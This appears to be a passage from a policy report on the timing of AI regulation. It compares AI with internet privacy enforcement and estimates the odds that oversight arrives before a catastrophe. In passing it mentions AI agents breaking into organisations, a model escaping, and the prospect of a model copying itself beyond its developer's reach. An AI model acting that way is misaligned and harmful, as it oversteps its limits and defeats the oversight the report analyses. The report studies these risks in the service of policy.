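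Unpredictable government orders could push AI developers to accept a statute, much as a stricter ballot initiative pushed companies to accept California's privacy act. In June 2026, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, while the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that AI executives who had supported President Trump's deregulation then complained that this improvised crackdown was worse than anything Biden had proposed. But the government lifted both restrictions within weeks, so the pressure was brief.

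### Whether AI has the same conditions

AI differs from internet privacy in at least five ways that affect timing:

| Condition | Internet privacy | Frontier AI | Likely effect on oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | People cannot recall leaked data, but most of the harm was limited | An escaped model or a deadly attack might be beyond repair | A stronger reason to act early, but no past disaster to point to |
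| Number of companies | More than 225,000 commercial sites on the FTC's 1998 list | A handful of developers | Faster |
| National security | A minor concern until Congress restricted data sales to rival countries in 2024 | Central from the start | Faster executive action, but also an argument against strict rules |
| Companies asking for rules | Most resisted in the 1990s and later wanted one national rule | Several chief executives support a regulator | Faster, but probably weaker |
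| Speed of change | Tracking grew over years | New abilities appear within months | Less time, and rules that go out of date sooner |

The most helpful difference from internet privacy is probably the small number of AI developers. A regulator could put staff inside every leading American laboratory, which the FTC could never have done with websites. But it would miss models developed elsewhere. Curi describes a recent campaign against South Korean financial organisations in which a hacker from China allegedly used Chinese AI models, including DeepSeek, to steal data from tens of thousands of bank customers. Anyone can download many such models, and an American law on frontier developers would not cover them.

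Vermeer points out that the internet posed no overt risk to human safety or national security when it began, whereas people have associated AI with both risks from the start. This helps explain why the government acted against Anthropic in June without waiting for Congress. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the resulting arrangements a "de facto" licensing system. The administration had not published the framework by mid-October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute.

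Security concerns also work against regulation. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, Cruz argues that the country that wins the AI race will spread its values through the technology, and says, "We cannot lose that race". Officials who believe this can treat a safety rule as a threat to security.

Vermeer also finds that governments had more success controlling older technologies that were physical, such as uranium, than those that were information, such as encryption software. AI involves both. A government can track the advanced chips needed to train a model, but a finished model is a file that anyone who has it can copy. Oversight will therefore work much better before a model leaves its developer's computers than afterwards.

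Companies do support rules, but only to a degree. In the summer of 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a self-regulatory body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the proposal. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. In response to Hassabis, Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that FINRA works only because it enforces federal securities laws under a government agency's supervision. An AI version without such a law would be closer to TRUSTe, the privacy seal scheme of the 1990s.

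Rapid change creates the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is easy to change, but its effects are hard to see. By the time the effects are clear, people depend on the technology and it is hard to change. Vermeer sees the early internet as an example. AI may already be reaching this later stage, because a large share of investment in the economy now depends on building AI infrastructure. Curi reports that planners at AI companies expect this to discourage Congress from slowing AI down.

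Politicians seem to have learned something from their earlier delays. Smith (2026), in *Politicians couldn’t keep kids off social media. They’ll try again with AI*, finds that leaders of both parties, in Washington and in the states, are confronting AI before it has become as widespread as short videos. This is good evidence that AI oversight will not simply repeat the timetable of privacy enforcement.

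### AI's timetable so far

This report counts the delay in privacy enforcement from June 1998. The closest equivalent starting point for AI is July 2023, when the White House showed that it knew about the problem by asking companies for safety promises.

| Step | Privacy, counted from June 1998 | AI, counted from July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| FTC order over a broken promise | 2 months (GeoCities) | None against a frontier developer so far |
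| Duty that does not depend on a promise | 7 years (BJ's Wholesale) | 2 years and 2 months (California's SB 53) |
| State law with duties and fines for a whole field | 20 years (California's privacy act) | 2 years and 2 months (SB 53) |
| Government action keeping a product from some users | 26 years (the NGL messaging app) | Just under 3 years (export controls on Anthropic) |
| General federal law | None after 28 years | None after more than 3 years |

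State legislation came about nine times faster for AI than for internet privacy. Illinois will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart. But the FTC has been slower, probably in part because few AI safety promises are as specific as the one GeoCities broke.

The comparison makes AI oversight look somewhat better than it should. People worried about the dangers of AI for decades before 2023, so an earlier starting date would be defensible and would make every AI step look slower. Also, the most important step for preventing a catastrophic lapse is a law that lets a government stop a dangerous model, and SB 53 is not that step.

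### Whether a warning will come first

After the summer of 2026, it already looks doubtful that AI's first serious harm will be a catastrophe. AI agents broke into real organisations and did limited damage, and lawmakers found out. Two years earlier, Vermeer had predicted that calls for a pause would fail without agreement on the risks, but thought an incident that made the public starkly aware of catastrophic risk might change that.

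Catastrophe may also be less likely than many people fear. *Dark Speculation* (2025) raises the possibility that a regulator will dramatically overestimate how probable or severe a disaster is, and therefore block or delay useful AI. This is a serious objection, because delay harms patients if the technology would have cured their diseases. The usual reply is that a government can lift a mistaken rule but cannot reverse a catastrophe. That justifies some caution even if catastrophe is unlikely, but it does not show how much.

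A limited disaster is also useful as a warning only if somebody acts on it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a mathematical model of a race between developers in which such a disaster does little to slow them down. A disaster would hurt both the leader and the follower, so a higher estimate of its harm doesn't make leading less attractive than following. A warning can even make a developer speed up if it believes its own system is safer than its rival's, because it has more reason to get there first. In this model, a warning has a decisive effect only if it leads governments to change the incentives, for example by making developers pay for the harm they cause.

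The race model assumes that companies act purely strategically, but real ones sometimes stop, as OpenAI did with one rollout in September. Still, the model's prediction fits the pessimists' main worry that companies will treat warnings as reasons to win the race and leave it to governments to slow it down.

Officials also need to recognise warnings. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) describes how other fields do this. European rules for financial firms, for example, group incidents that share a root cause, so several minor failures can count as one major incident. Some fields also require reports of near misses, many of which would fall outside SB 53's narrow definition of an incident.

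### Estimating the odds

A simple model can combine these considerations. It has four rates, each roughly the number of times per year that an event would be expected to happen:

- **r = 0.14:** strong oversight passes without a warning. The average wait would be about seven years, the time from June 1998 to the FTC's order against BJ's.
- **w = 0.5:** a warning incident serious enough to change the politics. The average wait would be two years.
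- **r′ = 0.5:** strong oversight passes once such a warning has happened. The average wait would again be two years.
- **c = 0.05 or 0.2:** a catastrophic lapse. The average wait would be 20 years or five years.

All these rates are assumptions. Only r is based on the privacy record, and even r is generous, because the BJ's order applied to only one company and imposed no fine.

At the start, three things could happen first: oversight, a warning or a catastrophe. The chance of each is its rate divided by the sum of the three rates. Oversight comes first directly with probability r / (r + w + c). A warning comes first with probability w / (r + w + c), and oversight must then still arrive before a catastrophe, which has probability r′ / (r′ + c). Adding the two routes gives the chance that oversight comes before a catastrophe:

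P = [r + w r′ / (r′ + c)] / (r + w + c)

At c = 0.05, oversight comes before a catastrophe in 0.5 / 0.55, or about 91%, of cases after a warning. The numerator of the formula is then 0.14 + 0.5 × 0.91, or about 0.595, and the denominator is 0.69, so P, the probability that oversight comes first, is about 86%. At c = 0.2, the same calculation gives about 59%.

Most duties in the SAFE AI Act would also not take effect until 18 months after it became law. The chance of getting through those 18 months without a catastrophe is e^(−1.5c), or 93% at the lower rate and 74% at the higher one. Multiplying by these figures reduces the chance that oversight comes before a catastrophe to about 80% and 44%.

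The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time. The first figure in each pair is the chance that the law passes before a catastrophe, and the second is the chance that it also takes effect before one.

| Assumption | c = 0.05 | c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original rates | 86%, 80% | 59%, 44% |
| Privacy's 24 years instead of 7 (r = 0.04) | 84%, 78% | 54%, 40% |
| Warnings make no difference (r′ = r = 0.14) | 74%, 68% | 41%, 31% |
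| The warning has already happened | 91%, 84% | 71%, 53% |
| The warning has already happened, but oversight passes at the slower rate of 0.14 until a new president takes office in January 2029 | 85%, 79% | 56%, 41% |

The choice between 7 and 24 years matters a great deal in describing the privacy record, but it changes the answer here by only 2 to 5 points. The rate of catastrophe matters far more, followed by whether governments respond to warnings. This limits the use of privacy to predict AI oversight, because the privacy record can supply a value for r but not for c.

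The last row is probably closest to the position in December 2026. The summer's break-ins were arguably the warning, and Trump's opposition to strict rules makes a strong federal law less likely before 2029. On these figures, if the yearly risk of catastrophe is 1 in 20, oversight is more likely than not to come in time. If the risk is four times higher and the law takes 18 months to take effect, oversight is more likely to come too late. Even in the better case, there is about a one-in-five chance that a catastrophe comes before the protections do.

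The model leaves out several things that could change these odds considerably:

- The rates are constant, but more capable models would probably cause more warnings and also make a catastrophe more likely.
- A warning leaves c unchanged. If developers race harder after one, as the race model suggests they might, and c rises from 0.2 to 0.25, the chance of oversight coming first after a warning drops from 71% to 67%.
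- Any strong law counts as a success. A law could instead fail in the way that Facebook's first order did, with reviews that missed the violations.
- An American law would not cover foreign developers or models that people have already downloaded.
- All catastrophes are equal and final, although a law passed after a smaller one would still be useful.
- Oversight has no cost, so the model cannot show whether a strict early law would be worth what it prevents.

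### Evidence that would change the rates

Events in Congress during 2027 will be the best guide to r. Republican cosponsors, a committee vote or a sign that Trump would accept a strong bill would each raise it. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, expects that the need to survive a presidential veto will favour light regulation. A light law would not count as strong oversight, and it could lower r if members of Congress felt they had dealt with the subject. States could raise r without Congress. A California law with the emergency shutdown power recommended in November's state report would count as strong oversight.

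The number of public incidents is a poor guide to w by itself, because better reporting raises the count even if the danger stays the same. Incidents that change lawmakers' positions are better evidence. Many AI industry insiders told Curi that they expect a major event within 6 to 12 months, most likely a cyberattack. If that means even odds within nine months, the yearly rate is about 0.9, nearly twice the assumed w. But nobody knows how many insiders hold this view or how representative they are, and OpenAI says it does not treat the scenarios in its planning exercises as inevitable. The event could also be either a warning or a catastrophe, so it is unclear which rate the forecast should raise.

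We will learn more about r′ as time passes. If the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 was the warning and r′ is 0.5, there is a 37% chance that no strong law will have passed by July 2028. If warnings make no difference, the chance is 76%. The first four and a half months of inaction are weak evidence, since the chance of no strong law in that time was 83% if r′ is 0.5 and 95% if warnings make no difference. A Democratic congressional aide told Curi that Washington had put partisanship aside during Covid and the 2008 financial crisis. Washington did act quickly both times, but only after enormous harm had begun, so these cases are better evidence of how it would respond to a catastrophe than to a warning.

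The rate of catastrophe, c, is the hardest to estimate. If c had been 0.05 since July 2023, the chance of reaching December 2026 without a catastrophe would have been 84%. At 0.2, it would have been 51%. The absence of a catastrophe therefore favours the lower rate only slightly, and even less given how much weaker the models of 2023 were.

Tests of whether developers can contain their models would be more informative. Anthropic's newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when researchers simulated one of the break-ins. If audits found similar improvement at every developer, that would be a reason to lower c. One confirmed case of a model copying itself to machines its developer could not reach would be a reason to raise c, probably above 0.2.
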